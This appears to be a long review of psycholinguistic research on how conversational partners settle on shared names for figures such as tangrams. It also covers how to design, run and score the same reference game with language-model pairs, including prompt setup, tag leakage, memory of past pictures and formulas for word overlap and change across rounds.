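Young children have similar expectations. In a 2010 study by Danielle Matthews and colleagues, described by Kronmüller and Barr, 126 children aged three to five followed instructions from two adults. The children were most confused when an adult switched to a new name for an object she had already named. They were also somewhat confused when the other adult used a new name, and often protested aloud. So their expectation was partly about the particular speaker and partly about what the object was called.

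### Priming, memory and models of the partner

Metzing and Brennan's listeners understood the old name just as quickly from someone who had never agreed to it. This result could support a simpler explanation of the whole phenomenon. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2004 that partners in a dialogue align largely through priming. Hearing a word makes it easier to retrieve, so the listener is more likely to understand it quickly and to use it in turn. The partners' habits converge without either needing to keep track of what the other knows.

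An experiment that Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar published in 2002 supports this explanation. Listeners followed instructions from a live speaker and also heard a recorded speaker through headphones. They found an object about 1,500 milliseconds sooner when they had heard its name before. Whether the name had come from the live speaker or the recording made a difference of only 50 milliseconds, which could easily be chance.

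Kronmüller and Barr proposed in 2007 that the delay Metzing and Brennan found arises in two steps. First, any new name for an old object confuses listeners, whoever uses it, because the old name gets in the way. Then, if the speaker is new, the listener realises that the speaker couldn't have known the old name, and recovers sooner. In their first experiment, listeners were slower with changed names within the first 600 milliseconds, regardless of who was speaking. The advantage of having a new speaker only appeared at around 1,500 milliseconds. In a second experiment, with fewer objects to choose from, it appeared at around 900 milliseconds. When listeners also had to remember a string of digits, it did not appear until after 2,400 milliseconds. This suggests that thinking about what a speaker knows takes effort, and that listeners do it mainly when something has gone wrong.

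Priming alone can't explain why speakers change their wording with a new partner and then change it back. Horton and Brennan (2016), in *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions*, discuss an experiment in which a speaker described tangrams to one partner for four rounds, to a second partner for the next four, and then to the first partner again. Speakers hedged when the new partner arrived. When the original partner came back, speakers returned smoothly to the perspective the two had first agreed on. If speakers simply reused their most recent wording, they would have kept what they had used with the second partner.

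But memory can explain this if the partner serves as a cue. Seeing an old friend reminds you of what you talked about last time, and seeing the first partner with the figure may likewise remind the speaker of the first name. On this account, the speaker's behaviour is partner-specific even though she never considers what the partner believes.

The two accounts are difficult to separate because the person who reminds you of a name is normally also the person who knows it. Barr and colleagues separated these roles in a 2014 experiment using people's names, such as "Kevin". Listeners identified Kevin faster when a friend who also knew him said the name than when a stranger did. The friend's voice helped about as much when the friend was only quoting someone who didn't know Kevin. If listeners had been working out whom the quoted person could mean, the friend's voice should have helped less.

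### Live partners

The main objection to these experiments is that many of them used recordings. Listeners can't reach an agreement with a recording, so they may never have had a pact. In 2009, Susan Brennan and Joy Hanna reanalyzed Metzing and Brennan's data, which came from live speakers, and found the advantage of a new speaker at 600 to 900 milliseconds, earlier than in Kronmüller and Barr's first experiment. It still came after a delay at 300 to 600 milliseconds that didn't depend on the speaker, although Brennan and Hanna doubted that listeners had begun to identify the object by then.

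Sarah Brown-Schmidt published a more direct test in the same year. Listeners who talked with two live speakers looked at the object faster when the person who had established a name was the one who repeated it, and this difference appeared within 600 milliseconds. The advantage disappeared when Brown-Schmidt cut the listeners' voices out of the recordings and played the rest to new participants. It returned in another experiment with live speakers.

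This is good evidence that taking part matters, and it fits the 1992 results for side participants, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Brown-Schmidt's planned analyses didn't find the delay for broken agreements that Metzing and Brennan had reported, while Kronmüller and Barr had found it twice with recordings. In a 2007 study by Hadas Shintel and Boaz Keysar, listeners watched a video of the speaker naming objects. Some watched alone and others watched with the speaker, so only the second group could assume that the speaker knew what they had heard. When the speaker later changed a name, both groups were slower by about the same amount.

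To sort this out, Kronmüller and Barr collected the original data from ten experiments. Their measure was how likely a listener was to be looking at the target, minus the average for the other objects. They found that:

- Listeners did better when speakers kept to an established name, whoever was speaking. This was the largest effect, and it was reliable from about 400 milliseconds after the speaker began.
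- An established name helped more when it came from the person who had established it. This extra benefit peaked at about 450 milliseconds and was no longer reliable by 700.
- A new name did less harm when it came from a different speaker. This was reliable only from about 800 milliseconds, but it lasted.

They also estimated how much of the overall effect depends on the speaker. Let *S* be the benefit of keeping a name over changing it when the speaker is the one who established it, and let *D* be the same benefit with a different speaker. Their index is

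2*S* / (*S* + *D*) − 1.

The index is 0 if the speaker makes no difference (*S* equals *D*) and 1 if the name helps only with the original speaker (*D* is 0). It averaged 0.55, which corresponds to a benefit with a different speaker a little under a third as large as with the original one. Much of the benefit was therefore specific to the speaker, and the rest would have occurred with anybody.

Kronmüller and Barr think the early, short-lived benefit is probably due to memory, because hearing a voice reminds listeners of the things that speaker has named before. If listeners were using knowledge of what the speaker meant, the benefit should have lasted as the sentence went on. The later effect looks more like reasoning about the speaker, since it gets weaker when listeners have something else to remember. This isn't certain either, because few experiments included an object with no earlier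 name, so it is hard to tell whether the old name slows listeners down or they are just slow to understand a new one. Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, still call the role of common ground in moment-to-moment understanding controversial.

Most of this dispute concerns what listeners do in the first second or two. Nadig and colleagues say that their experiment is somewhat separate from it, because they studied how people produce descriptions. I think the directors in the 1992 study are the hardest case for a pure memory account to explain. If a new matcher had only made "the stair climber" harder to recall, directors would have needed more words but had no particular reason to switch from "the" to "a". The switch makes sense if they were allowing for what the new matcher didn't know.

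### Figures the pair never discussed

If partners agree on how to see a figure, they should also come to describe similar figures more alike. But a pair's name for a figure might work more like a person's name. Knowing that someone is called Kevin doesn't tell you what to call the man next to him, however similar they look. To test which is right, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) recruited 163 pairs online for *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* and analysed the 151 with usable games.

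The researchers sorted tangrams into sets of three similar figures. First, each participant separately described 20 figures, two from each of ten sets. Participants then played the game in pairs with the remaining figure from each set. They played five blocks of six targets, swapping roles after each block. Finally, they described the original 20 figures again, now for each other, without replies or feedback.

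Five of the ten figures came up in every block of the game, while the other five came up once each, at different points, as controls. Pairs became more accurate, briefer and faster with the repeated figures, and improved much less with the controls. Practice and boredom can't explain this difference, because they would affect both kinds of figure equally.

Partners' descriptions of the figures they had not discussed were slightly more similar after the game than before it. Similarity rose by 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. The scores came from a computer measure of meaning that agreed with human judgments about 84% of the time in a separate check.

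It is less clear whether the repeated conversations caused the increase. Partners might have become more alike because they were describing the figures for a second time, or because they were now writing for a reader. If the conversations were the cause, the increase should have been larger for figures that resembled the repeated ones than for figures that resembled the controls. The estimated difference was tiny, and its range of uncertainty included zero, but a different statistic, the Bayes factor, favoured a difference by about 15 to 1. The controls were also a demanding comparison, because pairs had discussed each of them once. I think pacts probably carry over to similar figures, but this experiment shows it less firmly than the paper's title suggests.

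The effect of similarity supports the same reading. The more a new figure looked like one from the game, the more a player's description of it resembled what they had said during the game, though the relationship was nonlinear. Some of this would happen without any conversation, since two figures that both look like a man walking will get similar descriptions. But partners' agreement on a new figure depended more strongly on its resemblance to the discussed one after the game than before it. Partners gave more similar descriptions throughout for figures that most people name alike, but agreement grew by about the same amount for the other figures.

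### A checklist for claims about pacts

Anyone who claims that two partners have formed a pact, whether they are people or language models, should be able to answer most of these questions:

1. Do descriptions get shorter for repeated figures but stay long for figures that first come up late in the game? If both get shorter, the partners may only have got used to the task.
2. Does the pair keep a specific name after the other objects have changed and a simpler name would do?
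3. Does the director go back to longer, indefinite descriptions with a newcomer, and then shorten them again?
4. Does it matter what the newcomer already knows? A director who treats every newcomer alike may just be reacting to the change of partner, so at least one newcomer should have seen the earlier rounds.
5. Does the matcher do better than an overhearer who received the same words? If not, the names may simply be good descriptions.
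6. Does a changed name cause more trouble when it comes from the original partner than from a new one? Both speakers should also use the old name, to show how much of the effect is due to the name alone.
7. If the director works with someone else and then returns to the first partner, does the first pair's name return too?
8. Do the partners describe similar, undiscussed figures more alike than they did before the game, and more alike than people from different pairs do? A pair that fails this test may still have agreed on a label, but there is less reason to think that they agreed on a way of seeing the figure.
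9. If the claim is that one partner keeps track of what the other knows, is there a case where that would lead to different behaviour from memory alone? The experiment with the quoted name is a model for this, and few studies include anything like it.

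## Setting up the game for language models

Psychologists could assume that a student could see the figures, point to one and remember it in the next round. Anyone who runs the game with language models has to arrange all of this, and a mistake in the setup can easily look like a finding about pacts.

### Choosing the figures

Tangrams make it easiest to compare models with people, because so much of the human data comes from them. Short names are also most likely to appear with tangrams, since people readily see a dancer or a skater in the shapes. Zeng and colleagues chose photographs of baskets partly to avoid this advantage. They also suspected that the models' training data contains many descriptions of tangrams from earlier experiments, so two models might seem to agree on a name during the game when both had memorised it.

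Baskets have the opposite problem because most of them don't look like anything else, so descriptions may stay long for reasons unrelated to the partner. A few are shaped like a rabbit or a cat, so pairs can say "the rabbit" without having to invent a name.

Hua and Artzi used sets of four similar everyday photographs. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* objects that such photographs are much easier to tell apart than baskets, and come from a public labelled collection that may have been in the training data. If the targets are too distinct, the first descriptions are already short and accurate, leaving nothing to improve, but if they are too similar, no short name reliably identifies one of them. Colour can also make a game too easy. Wang and colleagues used tangram pieces in several colours and sizes, so a director could sometimes identify one with ordinary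 words like "small" and "green".

Another consideration is how many different names players give a figure. Junker and Zarrieß (2025), in *SCENEGRAM*, showed people 37 tangrams, each beside pictures of a scene such as a beach or beside plain patches of colour. Ten people described each combination. On average, the most common label made up 22% to 28% of their answers, depending on the scene. In repeated samples from four sizes of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, it made up 37% to 79%. People called one shape a crab, a bowl, a dog, a seal, a letter C or a spaceship, while the largest LLaVA model called it a house seven times out of ten and a boat the other three.

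Two copies of a model like that would often choose the same name without communicating. LLaVA is well behind current models, and the percentages depend on the sampling settings, so experimenters should measure this overlap for the model they plan to use. They can ask it to name each figure many times in separate sessions, then keep the figures that get many different names. They should also keep the surrounding pictures constant, because these can change the name. People were more likely to see a sink when the tangram was next to pictures of bathrooms.

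The matcher should have some figures that are never targets. Without them, the matcher can identify the last target in a round by elimination, with no description. In the basket experiment, the matcher chose from the 12 targets and 6 spares. (The paper's main text lists 4 spares, but its prompts and its picture of the materials show 6.) Elimination can also help a matcher who picks one figure at a time from a full grid. Jones and colleagues used each of ten tangrams as the target once per round, so a matcher who had kept track of nine could work out the tenth. This is probably easier for a model than for a student, because the model has the whole record in its prompt. If the matcher does this, accuracy will rise from the first target to the last within each round.

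### Checking perception before play

A pair that can't tell the figures apart will do badly however well it cooperates, so Wang and colleagues screened three models before the main experiment. Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 18.75% on a test of recognising the tags that marked the pieces. GPT-4o was accurate 90% of the time, but it often gave away the target's tag when a description was difficult. They tried GPT-5 in 12 configurations, combining four levels of reasoning effort with three levels of verbosity, and ran three sessions of each. They chose high reasoning and medium verbosity, because with those settings GPT-5 chose correctly 94% of the time and never gave away a tag.

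This was a reasonable way to find a competent player. But the verbosity setting partly determines how long a model's answers are, which is one of the things the game is supposed to measure. Experimenters should at least report the setting, and preferably repeat the game at another one.

A good perception check uses descriptions that people wrote for each other. *TRACE* does this with 991 first-round descriptions from the online tangram games. It compares six image-text encoders, which are programs that turn a text and an image into lists of numbers so that a well-matched text and image get similar numbers. For each description, the encoder ranked the twelve tangrams. The right one came first 15% to 39% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance and about 77% to 80% for people. (A later comparison in the paper gives 13% to 43% for the same six encoders.)

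These encoders come from the CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP families. They can't hold a conversation, and their scores are little evidence of what a frontier chat model like GPT-5 can see. But the experiment does show that such a check can be sensitive to wording. When the researcher added phrases such as "a black tangram silhouette of" to the descriptions, the scores of the two CLIP models he tested this way fell by five to six percentage points. He also found that CLIP did somewhat worse on shapes that people name in many different ways, but this explained at most about 7% of the variation between shapes, so human naming data is a poor substitute for testing the model itself.

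The check also has to leave out the history of the game. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave four open chat models a picture of twelve tangrams, lettered A to L, and descriptions from ten human games. Without earlier dialogue, the models were only slightly better than chance. With the earlier dialogue from the same game and the correct letters, they reached about 80%. But each tangram kept its letter throughout, so a model could learn that "ice skater" goes with a certain letter without using the picture at all. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the models could see the figures well.

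Finally, the check should present the same figures in several orders. In *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (2024), models described one of three pictures so that a partner could pick it out. Their descriptions changed when the researchers rearranged the pictures without changing anything else. If a model does this, it may change its description in the second round because of the new arrangement rather than in response to the partner.

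### Pointing without clicking

People click on a figure, but a model usually has to write something that identifies it. Wang and colleagues put a two-letter tag on every piece and used the same tags in both partners' pictures. When the matcher wrote "I know the answer!", the program running the game prompted it for the tag. The instructions barred the director from mentioning tags in its descriptions, and the program ended the session if the director did.

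GPT-5 leaked no tags in the pilot sessions with the chosen settings, but all 45 sessions of the main experiment ended with a leak. These sessions lasted about 20 single references on average, compared with 78 in the human games. As a result, a piece was the target only 1.7 times per session on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. This is a serious problem for a study of repeated reference. The leaks also suggest that a pilot should be as long as the real game.

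An undetected leak would be worse. If a pair used the tag as a name, their description would be very short, never change and nearly always work, just like a perfect pact. The simplest precaution is to leave the tags off the director's picture, since the director only needs to see which figure is highlighted. Similarly, in the basket experiment, the director never saw the numbers on the matcher's candidates, and the matcher wrote its choice in a separate field outside the chat. If the tags also change every round, a leak spoils one exchange and the session can continue. Experimenters who search for leaks automatically should avoid tags that are also words, such as "it" or "on".

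Location can give away the answer too. If both partners see the same layout, "top left" is enough to identify the target, so the two layouts need to differ, as they did in the 1986 experiment.

### The conversation

Hua and Artzi allowed the director one message per target, and the matcher then had to choose. Jones and colleagues did the same. This limit makes the word count easy to interpret, but a matcher who is unsure can only guess. Free chat lets the players fix a bad description, but the researcher has to separate the names from the questions and confirmations.

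The partners can keep the same roles or swap them. When one partner always directs, reuse of a name may only mean that the director is repeating itself. When the partners swap, each can adopt a name that the other introduced, and doing so is better evidence of entrainment. But a change in wording may then just reflect a change of director, and it is harder to tell which role a model is bad at. This matters especially when the partner is a person.

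Feedback is necessary in a game with silent matchers, but how much to give is less obvious. Jones and colleagues showed both partners the target and the matcher's choice after every reference, so the matcher could learn what an obscure name meant even after guessing wrong. In the basket experiments, feedback came after each round. In the later of these experiments, by Zeng and colleagues, the matcher saw which placements were wrong, but not which baskets belonged there. A study that compares people and models should give both the same feedback. Tan and colleagues told models the right answer but told people only whether they had been right, and they mention this as a possible reason for differences in performance.

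The 2026 studies also differ in how much the models could reason before replying. The first basket experiment turned reasoning off so that GPT-5.2 would answer quickly, as people in a chat expect. But the required output format still made the director list each basket's distinctive features, and the baskets the matcher might confuse it with, before writing its message. So the model still reasoned, and this encouraged it to describe each basket from scratch. Researchers who want to vary reasoning effort should keep the output format the same, or remove these lists.

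Two copies of one model are the easiest pair to run, but they may agree because they started with the same tendencies. Pairing different models reduces this problem, but their abilities and settings then differ too. The follow-up to the first basket experiment paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5, but ran each combination at most twice, too few times to separate these influences. Hua and Artzi instead tested matchers on recorded messages from human directors. This gives every model the same input, but a recorded director can't adapt to the matcher, so the test covers only the matcher's half of a pact.

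### Keeping the old pictures

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, the model's prompt contained the current round's picture and all the earlier dialogue, but not the earlier pictures. A student in the second round can see the same things, but also remembers the picture from the first.

Suppose a pair agrees in the first round that the third basket is "the scary rodent", a name that one human pair in the study came up with. In the second round, the baskets are reordered. The record still lists the third basket as the scary rodent, but a different basket is now third, and nothing in the prompt shows which one the name belonged to. The model has to compare the words with the new picture and find the best fit. This works well enough for "tall cylinder with two small handles", but much less well for a name that only made sense after some discussion. A model with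 this kind of memory therefore has good reason to keep using long descriptions. It also can't learn much from its mistakes, because the matcher's old candidate numbers no longer refer to the same baskets.

Zeng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, therefore kept the old pictures. For each past round, the prompt contained a heading with the round number, a picture marked with the right and wrong placements, and the transcript. The current picture came next, followed by the current dialogue. Jones and colleagues also kept past images in the context, as did Wang and colleagues.

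The missing pictures may explain some of the fall in accuracy in the first basket experiment, but no study has isolated their effect. Zeng and colleagues also changed the number of rounds, how the matcher saw its own progress, and the text around the pictures. The text may have mattered because, in the first experiment, the prompts for both roles said that earlier feedback "shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the same twelve came back every round. The later prompts explained that the baskets were the same and told the director to "carry forward useful names". A direct test would remove only the old pictures and keep everything else constant.

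Keeping pictures in the prompt also has risks, because a model may confuse them when there are many. In Hua and Artzi's standard game, each of the 24 references came with four photographs, so the prompt could contain 96 images by the end. IDEFICS, an older open model, could usually describe the right image when given up to four, but often mixed them up when given more. Using a single composite picture per round reduces the number of images.

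The photographs' labels also have to change from round to round. Hua and Artzi gave GPT-4 recorded human descriptions and varied how they presented the photographs. When they reshuffled and relabelled the photographs each round, GPT-4's accuracy was 89% in the first round and 91% in the last. When they showed the photographs only once, with fixed labels, it reached 100%. Showing them every round without reshuffling gave similar results, so the fixed labels seem to have helped more than the smaller number of photographs. As the researchers point out, GPT-4 may have been matching the words in a new description to earlier words with the same label, without looking at the photographs. One way to check is to remove the photographs and see whether the matcher still succeeds.

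### Three kinds of instructions

The instructions determine what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues stayed close to the instructions given to people in an earlier study, which let players talk as much as they wanted and didn't ask them to be brief. This tests whether models shorten their descriptions without being told to. But it doesn't give models the same reasons to be brief that people have, since long messages take people time and effort.

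The basket experiments gave models a general instruction: "Be concise but informative; favor short turns over longer ones." A model that shortens its descriptions under this instruction has worked out for itself that an old name is now informative enough. Jones and colleagues added a condition in which they told models directly to use analogies and to shorten their descriptions as the game went on. Zeng and colleagues adapted these orders for baskets, with lines such as "SERIOUSLY—in later rounds just 1-2 words". Such orders test whether a pair can manage with short names when told to use them, so success is not evidence that the partners would have adopted such names on their own.

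Other parts of a prompt can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues told the matcher to explain its choice of piece, which encourages it to repeat the director's words and so raises the count of shared words. In the basket experiments, the general-principle prompt included an instruction for the director to encourage confirmation before moving on, which makes it hard for the number of turns to fall. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their two prompts also differed in output format and in the instructions for how the partners should interact, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of the orders to be brief.

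### The main designs and a minimal one

The table compares four studies from 2026. The spare figures are those that were never targets.

| Choice | *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* | Jones and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 12 baskets | 10 tangrams | 20 coloured tangram pieces | 12 baskets |
| Spare figures | 6 | None | None, but targets recur irregularly | 6 |
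| Length | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | Until a tag leaks | 5 rounds |
| Conversation | Free chat | One message per target | Free chat | Free chat |
| Roles | Fixed | Swap after each single reference | Swap after each correct choice | Fixed |
| Feedback | After each round | After each choice, with the right answer | After each choice, right or wrong | After each round |
| Past pictures | Not kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
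| Model | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 |
| Instructions | General principle | Human wording, or orders to be brief | Close to human wording | General principle, or orders to be brief |

A minimal design could use 12 plain black tangrams as targets and 6 as spares, all of which the model names in several ways across separate sessions. Before play, the model should match human descriptions to these figures in several arrangements, without any history. The pair then plays six rounds in free chat with fixed roles, as in the 1986 study. The director's picture highlights the target but has no tags. The matcher's picture has a different layout and new tags each round, and the matcher enters its choice in a private field. After each choice, both partners learn whether it was right. Their prompts keep every past picture next to its dialogue.

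The instructions should follow the wording given to people, adding only what the model needs to play. Any instruction to be brief should go in a separate, otherwise identical condition. If there is money for more, the most useful additions are a set of baskets, a pair of different models, and a condition that removes only the old pictures.

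## Measuring success, effort and reuse of words

A few numbers can summarize a transcript of the game: how often the matcher chose correctly, how much the partners said, how long each description was, how many of its words came from the previous round, and how often directors used analogies. A pact should affect most of these numbers, but each can also change for other reasons.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of targets that the matcher identifies in a round. It has to be compared with chance, which is 8.3% when the matcher picks one of twelve figures and 25% when there are four. Scoring also differs between games. In a card-sorting game, a matcher who swaps two cards makes two errors, but one who puts a spare in place of a target makes one.

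Whether the matcher chooses the right basket doesn't always show whether the partners understood each other. In the first basket experiment, AI directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a matcher who understood the description still put the wrong basket in the slot. In one dialogue in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, the director seems to describe a different basket, yet the AI matcher places the right one.

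Partners can reach a correct choice without having agreed on anything. One of the GPT-5 directors that Wang and colleagues tested called a piece a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". Anyone who can see the piece can use this description, even without a shared history, and the pairs that wrote this way succeeded in 95% of single references. Messages can even get longer when a model is trained only to be understood. They grew by 7% over the course of a game in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025).

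Accuracy is still necessary, because a short name that the matcher doesn't understand is not a pact.

### Words and turns

A turn is everything one partner says before the other speaks. Wang and colleagues found that model pairs were slightly more efficient than human pairs in turns per correct guess (2.03 versus 2.56) but much less efficient in words. The models' turns averaged about 59 words and the people's about 7. Successful references averaged about 120 words for models and 21 for people. The difference probably isn't due to the people speaking while the models typed, since people tend to use more words in speech than in chat.

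The models' turn count also had almost no room to fall. The models started at about two turns, one for the description and one for the answer, and stayed there. People started at about five and came down to two. A flat turn count can therefore mean either that a pair hasn't become more efficient or that it started at the minimum.

Word counts are more useful, but studies count different words. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) counted everything the director said about a figure. The basket experiments use two totals for each round of twelve baskets. One includes every word both partners write, and the other includes only the content words in referring expressions, so it leaves out words like "the". When Zeng and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to be brief, the second total fell from 58.8 to 32.7 words per round, or from about 4.9 to 2.7 per basket. Comparing 32.7 with Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's 8 words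 per figure would make the model seem far wordier than people, because 32.7 is the total for twelve baskets.

The length of the referring expression is the most direct measure of the shortening a pact should produce, because it excludes questions and confirmations. But it can't show why the expression got shorter, or whether it still identifies the right object. In some of the less accurate sessions, Zeng and colleagues found stable labels, such as "dark round basket", that were too vague to distinguish one basket from several similar ones.

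How much a pair shortens its messages also depends on how long they were at the start. Hawkins and colleagues had planned to test whether pairs shortened more if their matchers wrote more in the early rounds. They later realised that the test was circular, because a matcher who asks questions makes the director write more at first, which leaves more to cut. Expressing the reduction as a percentage doesn't solve this problem, so a study should report the final length as well.

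None of these counts includes the matcher's effort. Vaduguru and colleagues measured it as the time people took to click after seeing a description. They compared speakers on the last repetition of each picture, when listeners already knew the pictures. A short message still takes less time to read, so a fast click is only weak evidence that the listener remembered the name. The measure is also hard to use when the matcher is a model, because a model's speed depends largely on hardware and settings. In the basket experiment, round times also included reading time and interface delays.

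### Two formulas for shared words

Overlap measures compare a description with the previous round's description of the same figure. Let *A* be the set of words in the earlier description and *B* the set in the current one. Jones and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both descriptions together:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

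The basket experiments use relative overlap, which divides the shared words by the words in the current description only:

*R* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|

(They apply it to content words, and if a word occurs twice in both descriptions, they count it twice.)

Suppose a pair first describes a figure with the words {person, ice, skating, two, arms} and later with {ice, skating}. Both words in the later description appeared in the first, so relative overlap is 2/2 = 1.0. The two descriptions contain five distinct words, so Jaccard similarity is 2/5 = 0.4. A second pair uses 30 distinct words in each description, 25 of which appear in both. Its relative overlap is 25/30 = 0.83. Its two descriptions contain 35 distinct words, so its Jaccard similarity is 25/35 = 0.71.

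| Pair | Words before | Words after | Relative overlap | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens to "ice skating" | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Keeps writing full descriptions | 30 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The pair that never shortened its descriptions scores well above the pair that did, because Jaccard similarity penalizes shortening. If a director only deletes words, the score equals the new length divided by the old one, so a director who cuts a description in half can't score above 0.5. The score can also rise just because a pair has stopped shortening. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, human pairs' scores rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 while their messages shrank from 20 words to 6. Some of that rise probably came from lengths levelling off rather than from partners sticking more closely to their names.

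Relative overlap doesn't penalise deletion, but it can reward vague descriptions. If the first pair had gone from five words to "person", it would also have scored 1.0, although "person" fits many tangrams. A long earlier description also makes a high score easier to get, because it contains more words to match. The second pair's score of 0.83 doesn't show that its description is still 30 words long. The two measures had a correlation of 0.87 in the basket data, so they usually agree, but they can disagree on the comparison that matters most here.

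Hua and Artzi use a third measure, the word novelty rate. It counts the words that a new message adds or substitutes, but not those it drops, and adjusts for the message's length. Going from the five-word description to "ice skating" would score zero. But in their 2024 experiments, an early Gemini model's rate fell only because its messages got longer. It kept adding or changing about the same number of words, so these made up a smaller share of each message. Two other models scored as very stable because they just repeated their first message.

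Length and overlap are also linked outside this game. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) examined Supreme Court hearings and discussions among Wikipedia editors, where speakers appeared to match each other's style. Most of this apparent matching disappeared once the analysis accounted for utterance length.

Measures that count exact words also miss obvious continuity between descriptions. If "rectangular picnic basket" becomes "rect picnic", relative overlap is only 0.5 and Jaccard similarity is 0.25. Measures of meaning can handle near-synonyms, but they may fail on a pair's private names, such as "Frank", short for "Frankenstein", which Hawkins and colleagues mention.

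### Repeating yourself or taking up a partner's words

With fixed roles, overlap between rounds mostly reflects the director's own repetition, and it can fall when the director adopts the matcher's words. In one basket dialogue, an AI matcher asked whether a rabbit basket had little feet, and the human director later began to describe it as "with feet". Because the measure only compares the director's descriptions with each other, "feet" counted as a new word the first time the director used it.

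Swapping roles helps only if the analysis separates a director's reuse of its own words from its reuse of its partner's words. Jones and colleagues compare each description with the pair's previous description of the same figure, whoever wrote it. If roles alternate and the figures come up in random order, about half of these comparisons will be between two descriptions by the same partner. The average could therefore be high even if neither partner ever adopted the other's names.

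Wang and colleagues group near-identical expressions into what they call lexical cores, then count only those that both partners use. About one in five turns in the human games contained such an expression, compared with 98% of the models' turns. A 59-word turn is almost certain to contain one, which is partly why they also compare real pairs with pseudo-pairs.

Matchers can also inflate this count by repeating descriptions back. In the first basket experiment, one AI matcher repeated a full description of a "tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket", including the size and position of its handles. The repetition shows that the matcher received the description, but not that it would choose those words itself.

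Jones and colleagues also compared overlap after correct and incorrect choices. Directors who keep a name because it worked should reuse more of it after a success than after a failure. However, some figures are easier to describe, and these may get both more correct choices and more consistent descriptions. Ruling this out requires comparing rounds with the same figure.

### Type of description

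Human pairs tend to end up describing a figure by analogy alone, so a shift from geometry to analogy suggests that partners have settled on a way of seeing the whole figure. When Jones and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label each description as analogical, geometric or mixed, it labelled 68% of the human pairs' descriptions as analogical, but only 5% of the AI pairs'.

These totals combine all the rounds, so they don't show whether either kind of pair moved towards analogies. A pair can also have a good pact on a geometric name such as "two triangles". There are fewer analogies for baskets than for tangrams, and an instruction to use analogies will produce more of them. Since the labels come from a model related to the one under test, people should also label a sample.

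### Extracting referring expressions

In free chat, researchers have to separate each description from the rest of the conversation. Hawkins and colleagues did this by hand, removing greetings, "ok" and comments about earlier mistakes, a step that affected 1,448 messages. They then joined everything the director had written about a target into one description.

The first basket experiment used GPT-5 instead. The prompt contained the transcript of a round and instructions to copy the describer's phrases for each target word for word, leaving out fillers. To check this method, the researchers ran it on 80 transcripts of human pairs doing a similar task, from which people had already extracted 800 expressions. GPT-5's extractions matched theirs with an average F1 score of 0.86.

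F1 combines two proportions. The version used here, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both extractions, with gaps allowed. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's words in that series, and recall, *Q*, is the share of the human annotator's words in it. Then

F1 = 2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*).

If the annotator marks 10 words and the model extracts 12, with 9 in common, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.82.

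A score of 0.86 is good, but it comes from human dialogue. AI directors write long descriptions, say what the basket is not, and often restate everything when the matcher asks for confirmation. An extractor that includes the restatement could nearly double the expression's measured length. If the director describes baskets out of order, the extractor may also assign a description to the wrong target, which would lower the measured overlap even if the names hadn't changed. The check should include transcripts from every kind of pair in the study.

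In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules to extract referring expressions, because models often began descriptions with phrases like "Image 1 is". In 50 hand-checked rounds, almost everything the rules extracted was a referring expression (precision 0.99), but they missed nearly half of the expressions (recall 0.55). (The reported F1 is 0.66, although these two figures combine to 0.71.) Prioritizing precision is reasonable, but the missed expressions may not be typical. A rule based on "Image 1 is" could easily miss "the red one again", the kind of expression a pact should produce.

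### Estimating change over rounds

The simplest way to summarise a trend is to fit a straight line to every pair's score in every round. The first basket experiment did this with ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error. Human pairs used 75 fewer words with each round, and this decrease was reliable. Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher used 129 fewer, but this decrease was not reliable, presumably because these pairs varied more.

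This method treats four rounds from one pair as if they came from four different pairs. It also hides the curve in the human data, where most of the shortening happens early. A mixed-effects model deals with the first problem by letting pairs and figures differ:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *u*(*p*) + *v*(*p*)*t* + *w*(*f*) + *e*

Here *y* is the length of pair *p*'s description of figure *f* in round *t*. The average starting level is *a*, and the main quantity of interest is *b*, the average change per round. The terms *u*(*p*) and *v*(*p*) allow for differences between pairs in starting level and rate of change. The term *w*(*f*) accounts for some figures needing more words than others, and *e* is the remaining variation. For accuracy, where each choice is right or wrong, a logistic version of the model estimates the odds of a correct choice.

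Leaving out *v*(*p*) means assuming that all pairs change at the same rate, which can make a trend look more certain than it is. Wang and colleagues' models of accuracy and turns have this limitation. But a full model may need more data than a study has. Hawkins and colleagues had 245,016 similarity scores when they compared descriptions across all their pairs, but they still had to let only the figures vary because larger models failed to converge. In another analysis, where errors were rare, they avoided this problem by using a Bayesian model with mild assumptions about how much pairs differ. Its estimate was nearly the same as the simple model's.

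When *y* is a length, using its logarithm often helps because the slope then measures proportional change. A slope of −0.3 means each round's description is about 26% shorter than the last. Without the logarithm, a cut from 60 words to 50 looks bigger than one from 10 to 5.

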